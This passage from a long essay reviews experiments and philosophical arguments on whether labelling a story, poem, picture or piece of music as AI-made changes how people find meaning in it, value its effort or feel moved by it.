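which is well below the 0.43 that Alex gets from people who aren't thinking about AI, even if Alex wrote every word.

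## Whether people look for a mind behind the work

People who receive a message of sympathy want to know whether the sender means it, and readers of a story often want to know what the writer meant by it. In the tide-table story, for example, the narrator reads out high water for the fourteenth, and the story never explains the date. A reader who thinks Helen Marsh chose it may wonder whether her father died on the fourteenth, or whether they had planned to go fishing that day, while a reader who sees the AI byline on the same text may assume the date is arbitrary and read on.

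Gibbs (1999), in *Intentions in the Experience of Meaning*, argues that much of what people understand in speech, writing and art comes from looking for a mind behind it. One of his examples is the headline "Drunk gets nine months in violin case". Readers easily see that the drunk wasn't locked inside the case, probably because they consider what a headline writer would be trying to report. Psychologists call the aim that an audience perceives behind a work its communicative intention. According to Gibbs, people only have to assume that somebody made the work for reasons the audience is supposed to recognise, and they needn't discover what the actual author had in mind.

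People who look for a mind behind a work can find meanings that nobody intended. The novelist Amy Tan described a master's thesis whose author counted more than thirty uses of the number four in *The Joy Luck Club* and connected them with four stages of a Buddhist philosophy. Tan had never heard of the philosophy, and decided she had simply used the number too often.

### Poets and a random program

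In 1991, Gibbs, Kushner and Mills ran three experiments to test whether people find more meaning in a sentence when they think somebody meant it. Participants read metaphors such as "A family album is like a museum", literal comparisons such as "An art gallery is like a museum", and nonsensical ones such as "A tortoise shell is like an art gallery". The researchers told some participants that famous twentieth-century poets had written the sentences, and told others that a computer program had put them together at random from a list of words.

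In the first experiment, people rated both the metaphors and the literal comparisons as more meaningful when they thought poets, rather than a program, had written them. In the second, people had to decide quickly whether each sentence meant anything. Those who thought poets had written the sentences accepted metaphors faster but took longer to reject nonsense. In the third, people wrote down what the sentences could mean, and came up with more interpretations when they thought poets had written them.

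The slow rejections suggest that people kept looking for a point before giving up. If the poets' names had just made them more alert, they should have rejected the tortoise shell sentence faster too. It may also be that people expected the sentences to make sense, so they were quick to accept them and slow to reject them. But that alone wouldn't explain why people in the third experiment thought of more interpretations.

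The two descriptions differed in more than whether the author was human. The poets' fame could have raised people's expectations, as Queneau's name could have in Haverals and Martin's experiment. And if a program picks words at random, it is sensible not to spend long looking for meaning in them. A language model chooses words by patterns it has learned from human writing, so readers who see an AI label today have less reason to stop looking. The effect of such a label is therefore probably smaller than the 1991 results suggest.

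People's idea of an author may have changed less than the technology. Leah Henrickson and Leo Leppänen ran an international survey in 2017–18 and again in 2024–25, and found that people still thought of authorship as something human (University of Queensland, *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI*, 2026).

### Imagining a story to music

Listeners often imagine stories when they hear instrumental music, even though it has no words. Some sounds tend to suggest particular scenes. For example, strong contrasts and repetition make people imagine a chase. In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) tested whether people imagine fewer stories when they think a computer composed the music.

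In their first study, Wu and Holmes played 99 American adults six one-minute clips of music by composers including Mozart, Debussy and Schoenberg. They produced the sound with software so that the music could pass for a computer's work, and told listeners that either a computer or a human had composed each clip. After each one, listeners reported whether they had imagined a story, and rated statements such as "I imagined a vivid story" from 1 to 6. Wu and Holmes averaged these ratings to measure engagement. Listeners then guessed who had composed the clip and said how sure they were, which gave a score from −100 (certainly a computer) to 100 (certainly a human).

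Most listeners imagined stories for some clips but not others. These listeners gave an average score of 25.4 to the clips that produced a story and −16.5 to the clips that didn't. Engagement also rose with the score, by about 0.007 points for each point. The difference between being certain of a computer and being certain of a human therefore went with a rise of

200 × 0.007 = 1.4

points on the six-point scale. Real AI music can't explain this, because people had composed all six pieces.

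But Wu and Holmes point out that imagining a story could instead have influenced who listeners thought the composer was. Listeners answered the questions about stories first, so someone who had just imagined a vivid scene may have concluded that a person must have written the music. The sound could also affect both answers. Atonal music, for example, may seem artificial and also make it hard to imagine a story.

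*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) offers evidence for the reverse explanation, that people think a human made a work because they like it. Chen and colleagues analysed a public online test from 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, and then named a favourite. People judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. The tendency was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that the poet was human.

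People may well infer that a work that moves them must have a mind behind it. These data can't prove that, since suspecting that a human made a picture could also make people enjoy it more. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports the same uncertainty about Czech poems. Readers liked poems less when they believed an AI had written them, although the AI's poems scored higher on average than the human ones.

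### Changing what listeners believe

In their second study, Wu and Holmes played eight piano clips to 300 listeners. Four were by Beethoven, Mozart, Ravel and Albert Ketelbey, and the other four came from AIVA, a composing program that had used the human pieces as models. The screen showed "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI" throughout each clip, and this label was sometimes false. Every listener heard two clips in each of the four combinations of real and stated composer.

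Listeners imagined a story for 50 per cent of the clips labelled AI and 57 per cent of those labelled human. Each person heard four clips under each label, so this is about one extra story under the human label for every three or four listeners. Engagement averaged 3.23 under the AI label and 3.42 under the human one (d = 0.17). Whether a human or AI had actually composed the clip made no reliable difference to either measure.

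The effect on engagement is much smaller than the first study might suggest. If belief had caused the whole of the earlier link, the labels would have needed to shift listeners' scores by only

0.19 / 0.007 = 27

points on a scale 200 points long. A label that says outright who composed the music should shift most people further than that. Much of the link in the first study therefore probably came from the music's sound, or from listeners deciding that a piece they enjoyed must be human.

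The label's effect also varied between pieces. All four AIVA pieces produced fewer stories and less engagement under the AI label. But among the human pieces, Ravel's went against this trend on both measures, and Beethoven's did on engagement. Wu and Holmes found weak evidence that the label lowered engagement more for AIVA's music than for the human music (p = 0.07). They suggest that listeners may hear something artificial in AIVA's music that makes the label more convincing.

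Wu and Holmes say the AI label suppressed stories, but the human label could equally have encouraged them, because nobody in the second study heard the music without a label. The first study offers only a rough comparison. Its listeners imagined stories for an average of 51 per cent of the clips by the four composers used again in the second study, close to the figure for the AI label. But their engagement averaged 3.43 across all six clips, almost the same as for the human label.

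How the music was played may matter more than the label. In an earlier study by Margulis and colleagues, live recordings of the three pieces that most readily suggested stories did so for an average of 76 per cent of listeners, compared with 51 per cent for Wu and Holmes' software versions. This drop of about 25 percentage points is more than three times the gap between the labels. The sound may not account for all of it, because the two studies used different listeners and Wu and Holmes had told theirs that a computer might be the composer.

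Before the second study, Wu and Holmes ran two experiments with longer descriptions of the composer. One description said that an AI had learned from Impressionist piano pieces with an "exuberant, burbling sound". The results mostly pointed the same way but were too weak to rule out chance. Wu and Holmes call these experiments preliminary because they used many fewer people or pieces. The weak results don't show that the label has no effect, but the evidence that it affects imagined stories depends heavily on one successful experiment with eight pieces.

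### Whether the music seems to be trying to say something

Wu and Holmes also asked listeners how much the music seemed to be "trying to express something, such as an intention". In the first study, listeners who gave higher answers imagined more stories and found them more engaging, even among listeners with similar beliefs about the composer. Beliefs about the composer no longer predicted either measure among listeners who perceived equal intention. In the second study, the AI label lowered perceived intention, which again predicted both measures.

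This would make sense if listeners search less when they think nobody is trying to tell them anything. But the label also made the music seem less enjoyable, moving and intense, and these impressions predicted imagined stories too. A bored listener might well have answered that the music wasn't trying to express anything. As with authenticity in Raj and colleagues' experiments, the researchers randomly assigned the label but not the belief that is supposed to explain its effect. They were also exploring the data here, rather than testing a prediction they had registered in advance.

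Wu and Holmes analysed the stories people described in the first study and found no sign that beliefs about the composer affected what the stories were about. They suggest that people from the same culture share strong associations between sounds and meanings, which would limit the effect of the composer's identity. If so, listeners who believe a human composed the music may search for a story more often or harder, but the stories they find are much like anyone else's.

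In the theoretical paper *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, Dolese (2026) argues that people value art by reconstructing how someone made it, including the moment of insight and the physical work. In this view, an AI label would take away more than an intention to communicate. It would also make the history of the work hard to imagine, even if the result is beautiful.

### Art as the expression of feeling

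In *What Is Art?* (1898), Leo Tolstoy defines art as one person deliberately passing on feelings they have lived through, so that other people feel them too. His example is a boy who meets a wolf and tells the story so that his listeners feel his fear. The boy can even invent the wolf, as long as he has felt such fear. So Tolstoy wouldn't mind if Helen Marsh had made up the glovebox, provided someone involved had felt the grief.

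Tolstoy also predicts that people will start to resist a work when they sense that the artist doesn't feel what it expresses. That fits the lower ratings and weaker absorption that AI labels produce. But the evidence is against his claim that the power to infect an audience with feeling distinguishes real art from counterfeits. Shen and colleagues' readers, when they didn't know about the AI, empathised more with the story GPT-3.5 wrote in reply to theirs than with a real person's story. In the online picture test, Chen and colleagues found that, whatever people thought of AI art, at least a third of them chose an AI picture as their favourite while believing a human had made it.

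A follower of Tolstoy could answer that the feeling was real and belonged to the people whose writing and pictures the AI had learned from. That may be partly true, but Tolstoy's definition requires the artist to pass on a feeling deliberately, and those people didn't choose to pass on their grief in a story about tide tables.

In *The Principles of Art* (1938), R. G. Collingwood says that an artist begins with a feeling she can't yet identify and discovers what it is by expressing it. Someone who sets out to produce a feeling chosen in advance in an audience is practising a craft. By this standard, a person who asks a chatbot for three sad sentences about a dead father is ordering craft, and so is a greetings-card company that pays a human for a sad verse. Collingwood's distinction therefore doesn't simply separate people from machines.

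Collingwood also thought that readers who understand a poem use the poet's words to express their own feelings. Readers could do that with the tide-table story whether a person or an AI wrote it. A woman whose father has died might discover from the last line that she still wants to tell him things. An AI label might make her less likely to read the story this way, but it wouldn't make what she discovered about herself untrue.

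Wu and Holmes found that beliefs about a composer can affect how much people imagine, but this bears only loosely on Tolstoy's and Collingwood's theories. Someone who imagines a chase while listening to Beethoven hasn't necessarily caught a feeling of Beethoven's or expressed one of their own. Tolstoy and Collingwood were also trying to define art, and a definition can be right even if audiences don't notice when a work fails to meet it.

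### Critics who wanted to ignore the author

In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that critics should stop appealing to what authors intended. Readers usually can't find out what a poet intended, they said, and even if they could, it wouldn't be a good standard for judging the poem. If the poet succeeded, readers can see the intention in the poem itself, and a diary can't add what the poem lacks. On this view, the tide-table story should be just as good or bad whether the byline names an AI or Helen Marsh.

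Irvin (2006) notes in *Authors, Intentions and Literary Meaning* that this isn't a strong objection to everyone who cares about intentions. The best evidence of what an author meant is usually the work itself, so a critic who wants to know what the author meant also has to read it closely.

Wimsatt and Beardsley thought that readers could find a meaning in the text. In *The Death of the Author* (1967), Roland Barthes went further and argued that readers make the meaning. *The Incalculability of the Generated Text* explains that Barthes saw the author as a product of everything already written, who absorbs existing texts and, partly unconsciously, recreates them in a new one. That description sounds a lot like a language model, so on this view an AI differs from Helen Marsh less than most readers would suppose.

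In the 1991 experiments, people found fewer meanings in sentences when they thought a program had written them, and Wu and Holmes' listeners imagined fewer stories under the AI label. Losing the author therefore doesn't seem to free most people to make their own meanings, as Barthes hoped it would. But these people weren't trying to read as he recommended. A critic who sets the author aside on principle still expects to find meaning in the text, whereas the 1991 participants had been given a good reason to expect none.

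Experiments can show that people look for a mind behind a work, but not whether they should, so Wimsatt and Beardsley could accept all of these results without changing their minds. They also thought that critics shouldn't judge a poem by the emotions it causes, so they could say that a byline distorts people's reading and that the experiments measure how much.

*Creating a digital poet* (2026) found that readers trained in the humanities couldn't reliably tell poems written with AI from human ones when they saw no names. This suggests that knowing who wrote a poem may change what it means to readers, but may not be necessary for them to find meaning in it. Wu and Holmes' figures are consistent with this, since listeners still imagined stories for half of the pieces labelled AI.

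### What a text means if nobody meant it

Suppose two readers disagree about the end of the tide-table story. One thinks the narrator half believes her father can hear her, and the other thinks she is making a sad joke. Philosophers disagree about what would make one of them right. Actual intentionalists think it depends on what the author meant. Conventionalists think it depends on the rules of the language, perhaps together with context. Hypothetical intentionalists think it depends on the best guess an informed reader could make about what an author meant.

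In *Texts Without Authors*, Vlaad (2025) applies these theories to AI writing, assuming that a language model has no intentions. The table shows roughly what each theory then implies.

| Theory | What settles the meaning | If an AI wrote the story |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme actual intentionalism | Whatever the author meant, even if the words don't normally mean that | It has no meaning, though readers can still find it significant |
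| Modest actual intentionalism | What the author meant, if the words allow it | It is meaningless on one version, and means what the words normally mean on another |
| Conventionalism | The rules of the language, perhaps with context | It means what the words normally mean |
| Hypothetical intentionalism about the actual author | The best guess about what the real author meant | There is no author to guess about |
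| Hypothetical intentionalism about a postulated author | The best guess about what an imagined ideal author would have meant | It means what that imagined author would have meant |

Extreme actual intentionalism is hard to defend even for human authors' work. In one poem, William Carlos Williams apologises for eating some plums. Irvin points out that if Williams had meant "peaches" when he wrote "plums", the poem would be about peaches on this theory, and no reader could tell. Modest intentionalism avoids this by limiting the author's choice to meanings the words can have. With an AI there is nobody to choose, so it would stay open whether the narrator is sincere or joking.

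Conventionalism seems to fit AI best, because it doesn't need an author to explain what a work means. But Irvin raises the problem that words mean different things in different communities, and the obvious way to choose a meaning is to ask which community the author came from. That is harder to answer for a language model, which learns from writing by people from almost everywhere.

Vlaad prefers the postulated author theory, in which a reader imagines a competent person writing the exact words of the text and works out what that person would have been trying to do. Gibbs thinks people understand language in general in much the same way. The theory would also explain how people can find meaning in work they know an AI made. They can imagine an author for it, though the AI label may make them less inclined to do so.

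Vlaad argues that something without an author can still be a text, and imagines wind blowing rocks into the shape of a line of Shakespeare. The rocks become a text only when someone photographs them and presents them to an audience as one, even though the photographer noticed the words and didn't write them. Vlaad thinks AI writing also becomes literature when a human curator presents it that way. Vlaad accepts that many such texts may have no definite meaning, but argues that some do. One example is *Death of an Author*, a detective novella about a murder involving an AI company, which Stephen Marche produced almost entirely with ChatGPT and similar models. Vlaad argues that the novella is plainly about people's relationship with AI.

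But Marche's book isn't a very good example of a text that nobody meant. He used the models to make a book about AI, so its theme could easily be his own. An actual intentionalist could say that the book means what Marche intended it to mean. A better example would be a story that somebody got by typing "write a story" and published without reading.

It also isn't certain that a language model means nothing by what it writes. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the idea that models are like photocopiers or printing presses, since even a new sentence from a model could get its meaning from the human writing it learned from. The difficulty they then raise is that a model can apparently invent a name and use it to refer to something new, and no earlier human writer could have given that name its meaning. One solution is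 that models have beliefs and intentions of their own. They note that some philosophers would accept this simply because it explains the models' behaviour well, without supposing that the models are conscious.

If those philosophers are right, an AI could mean something by the fourteenth without ever having missed a father. Actual intentionalists would then have an author whose intentions they could consult, but Tolstoy would still be unsatisfied. The label experiments can't settle which view is correct, because they measure people's beliefs about AI, which could be wrong.

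*The language of the digital air* discusses how books written with AI come with extra material that presents a human as prompter, editor or curator. *ReRites*, for example, is a twelve-volume set of AI-generated poems that David Jhave Johnston arranged and edited in 2017 and 2018. Readers who don't believe the model meant anything by a line can still look for Johnston's reasons for keeping it.

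## Whether seeming effort explains the difference

Readers of *ReRites* may also be impressed by how hard Johnston worked to edit twelve volumes of machine-written poems. People often treat effort as a sign of quality, a mental shortcut that psychologists call the effort heuristic. It offers a simple explanation for the disclosure penalty. Helen Marsh might have spent a weekend on her three sentences about the tide tables, but readers who are told that an AI wrote them may assume it took a second or two, and think less of the sentences as a result.

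### A poem that took 4 hours or 18

In *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), Justin Kruger and colleagues named the habit of judging a work's quality by the effort that seems to have gone into it. In their first experiment, all participants read the same poem. The researchers told half of them that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and the other half that the poet had spent 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem higher on a combined measure of liking and quality, and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it.

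The second experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Some participants heard that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, while the rest heard the reverse. Both groups tended to prefer whichever painting had supposedly taken longer. People who called themselves art experts relied on the stated hours as much as everyone else.

In the third experiment, people looked at a picture of medieval armour that a blacksmith had supposedly made in either 15 or 110 hours. The number of hours made more difference when the picture was blurred, as one would expect if people use effort as a shortcut for judging quality, because they need it most when they can't see the quality for themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Do we overvalue the difficult?* (2003) concluded that people probably overrate difficult high culture and underrate anything accessible, such as *Seinfeld*.

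The poem experiment is the most relevant to AI writing, but its result is the least dependable. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments with people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The painting result replicated, but the poem result didn't. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it on Prolific, with mixed results. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists no other attempt.

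People's beliefs about art also affect what they conclude from effort. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent, and found that this changed what they inferred from the hours an artist spent. Someone who believes in talent has little reason to rate a poem lower because it took only an afternoon. For everyday drawings, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, report an "effort-derogation effect", in which effort apparently makes people judge the work less favorably. Perhaps people see hard work on a simple drawing as a sign of low skill.

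### Pictures labelled as human or AI

These experiments all concerned work by people. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of an AI label. They took 30 pictures from Artbreeder, a website that makes images with machine learning, and labelled each one at random as created by a human or by AI. In their first study, 149 people rated the pictures from 1 to 5 for liking, beauty, profundity and monetary value. All four ratings were lower under the AI label.

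In the second study, another 148 people also rated how much emotion each picture stirred in them, how easily they could imagine a story in it, how personally meaningful it was and how much effort had gone into it. They guessed how long it had taken to make as well. The AI label lowered every one of these ratings too. Bellaiche and colleagues then estimated how far each of the new ratings predicted the original four when the others were equal:

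| Rating | Effect of the label, first study (d) | Per point of emotion | Per point of story | Per point of personal meaning | Per point of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Profundity | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Worth | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Emotion was most closely linked to whether people liked a picture, and effort to what they thought it was worth. The AI label also lowered ratings of worth the most. This fits the blurred-armour result, because people know whether they like a picture but can only guess what an unfamiliar one would sell for. Effort may therefore explain more of the label's effect on price than of its effect on feeling.

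For liking and beauty, the story and effort figures in the table apply only to pictures labelled as AI-made. An extra point of perceived effort went with 0.23 extra points of liking under the human label, compared with 0.11 under the AI label. But people still gave higher ratings to AI-labelled pictures that seemed to have taken more effort, and the label made no reliable difference to the link between effort and either profundity or worth. Bellaiche and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that the effort heuristic may exist only for human work.

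Their results also contain an apparent preference for AI. For liking, the human label's advantage over the AI label was

−0.28 − (0.09 × story) + (0.12 × effort)

A picture that scored 3 for both story and effort was therefore rated 0.19 points lower under the human label than under the AI label. Pictures got higher ratings under the human label only when people gave them the top score for effort. But this comparison is flawed, because someone who sees effort and a story in a picture labelled as AI-made probably already likes it. Raj and colleagues' comparison of readers who credited a story with equal effort had the same flaw.

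### Two and a half hours or six minutes

Todasco and Joselyn Cesare studied the role of effort in fiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both of their vignettes in May 2025. The human byline was "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", and the AI byline was "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing". After reading one vignette, people estimated how long the author had spent writing and refining it. The ratings below are averages of creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, each rated from 1 to 7.

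| Byline | Readers | Typical guess | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. Taylor | 77 | 148 minutes | 4.72 |
| None | 94 | 75 minutes | 4.37 |
| Claude | 83 | 6 minutes | 4.52 |

The typical guess is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very long guesses. The ordinary average for J. Taylor was almost 19 hours.

Compared with the human byline, the AI byline cut the guessed time by 96 per cent but the rating by only 4 per cent. The standard deviations were 1.28 for J. Taylor and 1.54 for Claude, so s is about 1.42 and

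d = (4.72 − 4.52) / 1.42 = 0.14

The margin of error for groups of this size is about

1.96 × √(1/77 + 1/83) = 0.31

so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.45. The true effect could be a slight preference for the AI byline, or a penalty as large as the drop in absorption among Messingschlager and Appel's German readers.

With groups this small, the experiment would have only about a one in three chance of detecting a penalty of 0.25, the average in Raj and colleagues' work. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 250 readers for each byline. Todasco and Cesare accept that the result is therefore consistent with a small penalty.

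They also dropped 43 of their 300 participants for forgetting what the author line said. They dropped 27 per cent of those who read the vignette *Firefly Summer* under J. Taylor's name and 12 per cent of everyone else, so the remaining readers in the first group may have been more attentive than those in the other groups.

People's attitudes to AI made a clearer difference than the byline did. Those sceptical of AI were less willing to recommend a vignette when it was labelled as written by AI rather than by a human, but this gap disappeared among people who were very positive about AI.

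### Enjoyment can also make people see effort

Under all three bylines, readers who thought the vignette had taken longer to write tended to enjoy it more. The correlation was 0.37 for Claude's byline and 0.33 for each of the other two. Todasco and Cesare had predicted this link for the AI byline, and they take it as support for the effort heuristic.

However, a reader who enjoys a story may conclude that it took a lot of effort to write. The readers who saw J. Taylor's name probably did something like this. They enjoyed *Firefly Summer* more than the other vignette, *The Endless Summer* (5.44 and 4.79), and guessed that it had taken longer to write. Both vignettes had the same byline, so the readers must have based their guesses on the text or on their own reaction to it.

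Todasco and Cesare's mediation analysis gives another reason for doubt. They used the logarithm of the guessed time, so that going from 5 minutes to 10 counts about as much as going from 50 to 100. For *The Endless Summer*, the AI byline lowered this figure by 2.476, and each unit of it went with 0.401 points of enjoyment. If guessed time caused enjoyment, the byline should have lowered enjoyment by

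2.476 × 0.401 = 0.99

or about a whole point. In fact, enjoyment was 0.11 points higher under the AI byline. The analysis can only account for this by giving the AI byline a separate benefit of 1.11 points that cancels out the harm. It is hard to see why Claude's name would please readers that much. More likely, a good part of the link runs from enjoyment to guessed time.

The other vignette, *Firefly Summer*, fits the effort heuristic much better. The same calculation predicts a drop of 0.61 points, and the actual drop was 0.56. With only 67 to 79 readers in each of these comparisons, the difference between the vignettes could easily be due to chance. But the readers who saw no byline are also evidence against the heuristic. Their guesses of the writing time were about 12 times as long as those of readers who saw Claude's name, yet their ratings were no higher.

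### Changing the effort behind a machine's work

Kruger and colleagues avoided this problem by telling people how long the poet had taken. The same method would work for AI, and Todasco and Cesare call for experiments that directly vary the effort behind both human and AI work. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the causes of people's aversion to AI art to future experiments.

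A study by Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues, which Bellaiche and colleagues describe, comes closest to testing whether seeming effort explains the difference. People were less biased against computer-made art after watching videos of robots painting it. They may have been responding to the robot's visible effort. But the videos also gave the machine a body and made it seem more human, so effort was only one of the things that changed.

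Asking people about effort doesn't separate it from authorship either. A survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026) asks whether people would prefer a work made by a human "with visible effort" or a similar one made by an AI "with no process". Someone who picks the first could prefer it because of the effort or because a human made it.

A better experiment would give everyone the tide-table story. It would tell one group that Helen Marsh wrote it in ten minutes and another that she took a month. It would tell a third group that an AI wrote it in two seconds, and a fourth that the AI ran for 18 hours and worked through thousands of drafts. If time is what counts, readers should rate the story higher when they are told it took longer, whether they think Marsh or the AI wrote it.

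Telling readers that an AI spent longer on a story might well not make them value it more, because "effort" can mean either time or strain. People don't admire a dishwasher for running for two hours. If readers care about the patience and doubt an author went through to write a story, extra computing time shouldn't impress them.

People seem to value ideas less than labour. Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) ran seven studies with 1,463 participants, who read about one person supplying an idea and another carrying it out. Participants thought the person who did the work deserved more of the ownership and the money, even when they had supplied the idea themselves, and the researchers traced this to perceived effort. Someone who asks a chatbot for a sad story supplies the idea, and few people think of the chatbot as working hard. That may be one reason why Raj and colleagues' readers gave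 no extra credit to a person who had used AI.

### Art as an achievement

If effort is only a shortcut for judging quality, readers should be able to ignore it once they have read the text closely. Some philosophers, however, think what the artist did matters in its own right.

Denis Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes* (1979), imagines a listener who is dazzled by the speed and accuracy of a recorded pianist, then finds out that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. It sounds the same as before, but the listener had been admiring a feat that nobody performed. Dutton thinks forgeries are objectionable because they too misrepresent what somebody achieved. Similarly, a reader of the tide-table story might admire Helen Marsh for holding back the word "Dad" until the last sentence, but if an AI wrote the story, no grieving daughter showed that restraint.

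Gregory Currie, in *An Ontology of Art* (1989), treats how the artist arrived at the finished result as part of the work's identity. David Davies, in *Art as Performance* (2004), identifies the work with the artist's activity, which people appreciate through the text or the painting. On either view, Helen Marsh and an AI that produced the same three sentences would have made two different works. An experiment that changed only the label would then keep the text the same but not the work, and readers who scored the two versions differently wouldn't necessarily be mistaken.

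But people also enjoy sunsets, which nobody achieved, so achievement can't be the only thing they value. Dutton's view is easiest to defend if achievement is one source of value among several. In that case, an AI label should lower people's opinion of a picture's beauty less than their opinion of it as an accomplishment. Bellaiche and colleagues' results fit this, since the label lowered ratings of beauty much less than ratings of worth. Their participants may also have been thinking of market price, since anyone can get another AI picture for almost nothing.

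### Quick masterpieces and slow failures

Kafka wrote his story "The Judgment" in a single night in September 1912, between ten in the evening and six in the morning. Many readers are more impressed by the story when they learn this, although the effort heuristic implies that they should think a little less of it. Dutton, Currie and Davies can explain this reaction, because writing such a story in eight hours is a greater feat than writing it in a year.

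James Whistler tried to defend quick work by counting the years of learning behind it. In 1877 he sued the critic John Ruskin for libel over a review of one of his paintings. At the trial the following year, Ruskin's lawyer asked whether Whistler wanted two hundred guineas for two days' labour, and Whistler replied that he asked it for the knowledge of a lifetime. If training counts, the same defence could apply to a language model, which learned from far more text than any person could read. The readers who guessed six minutes for Claude evidently didn't count its training, but they were asked only about writing and refining the story.

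Failures that took years of work are a problem for anyone who thinks effort is valuable in itself. In Balzac's *The Unknown Masterpiece*, the painter Frenhofer works for ten years on a portrait of a woman. When two other painters finally see it, they find a confusion of colours with one beautifully painted foot. Ten years of work haven't made it a good painting. They haven't made it an achievement either, because Frenhofer failed at what he set out to do.

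Jackson Pollock's critics also seem to have been judging achievement. Marginal Revolution notes that they attacked him for paintings that "anyone could have done". That complaint is about skill, and it would apply even if each canvas had taken a year. Readers may have a similar complaint about AI. Anyone with a chatbot can get a competent sad story, so producing one is no longer much of an achievement. If so, telling readers that the AI ran for 18 hours would do little to raise their ratings.

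A machine that writes well is a great achievement by its engineers, and a reader can admire the tide-table story as engineering. But the engineers didn't decide to put the tide tables in the glovebox, so that admiration isn't for anything specific in the story.

### Counting choices

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, a 2024 essay for *The New Yorker*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that art results from making a great many choices. A writer makes roughly one choice for every word, so a story of ten thousand words involves about ten thousand choices. Somebody who types a short prompt makes far fewer, and the model fills in the rest by averaging or imitating what other writers have done. The tide-table story has 49 words, compared with eight in the prompt "write a sad story about a dead father."

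Chiang's account fits quick masterpieces, since Kafka made thousands of choices in one night. It also allows for Frenhofer, who made choices for ten years and still failed, because choices can be necessary for art without guaranteeing that it is good. Very short works fit less well. A haiku contains only a handful of words, and Marcel Duchamp made *Fountain* (1917) by choosing a urinal, signing it and submitting it to an exhibition. A few choices can evidently be enough if they are the right ones, so the number of choices is at best a rough guide.

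Chiang's argument also doesn't rule out art made with AI. In the essay, he gives the example of the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, revising his prompts along the way, to arrive at 20 for an exhibition.

People who see only the label "AI" can't tell whether somebody worked like Miller or accepted the first result. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) separates the amount of effort from whether the person or the AI leads the creative process. An experiment could separate the two by telling some readers that a person chose the tide-table story from 5,000 drafts, and others that the AI wrote 5,000 drafts and chose the story itself. The number of drafts would be the same, so a difference in ratings would suggest that readers care who chose the story.

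## Whether the feeling changes or only the verdict

Suppose one reader of the tide-table story sees the AI byline and rates how much it moved her at 3 out of 7, while another sees Helen Marsh's name and rates it 5. The first reader may have been less moved. Or she may have been just as moved but given a lower score because she disapproves of machines writing about dead fathers or is embarrassed that a machine's story affected her. She may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and tried to help, which psychologists call experimenter demand.

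Demand effects are a bigger worry in some experiments than in others. Most of Raj and colleagues' readers saw one story under one byline, so they had little to compare. Wu and Holmes' listeners heard music under both labels, so anyone who thought AI music ought to be less stirring could easily answer that way.

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, point out that a rating given afterwards can't separate what people experienced from what they are willing to say. Researchers therefore need signs of feeling that people can't easily adjust to suit their opinions, such as how long they read, what they give up to read more, or their heart and brain activity. Researchers can also change the label after people have experienced the work. The feeling has already happened by then, so an honest report of it should stay the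 same even if their verdict changes.

### Paying to finish a story

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared readers' opinions of a story with what they would give up to finish it. In December 2024 they gave 654 Americans a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, which GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown. Everyone first read a short biography of Brown. Half the readers then learned that ChatGPT had written the story. The others heard nothing more, so they had good reason to think Brown had written it.

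The story broke off as the professor began replying to a student. Readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend copying out text for it. They knew that the researchers would pick an amount at random, and that anyone who had offered at least that much would give up the amount picked and get the ending. Readers who exaggerated could therefore give up more than the ending was worth to them, and those who offered too little could miss it.

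The AI label lowered the story's ratings by 0.28 standard deviations on a combined score that included authenticity, atmosphere and interest in the characters. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents and about two seconds of work. Reading time was about 2 per cent shorter under the AI label, which could easily be chance. Readers didn't know they were being timed, so they can't have adjusted their speed to please the researchers.

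This looks like good evidence that readers marked the story down without enjoying it any less. However, ratings and offers were only loosely connected to begin with. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations should have lowered the average offer by only

0.28 × 4.8 = 1.3

cents, from about 18. The margin of error on the difference between the groups was roughly 2 cents either way. The experiment therefore can't rule out that offers fell by just as much as the ratings would predict.

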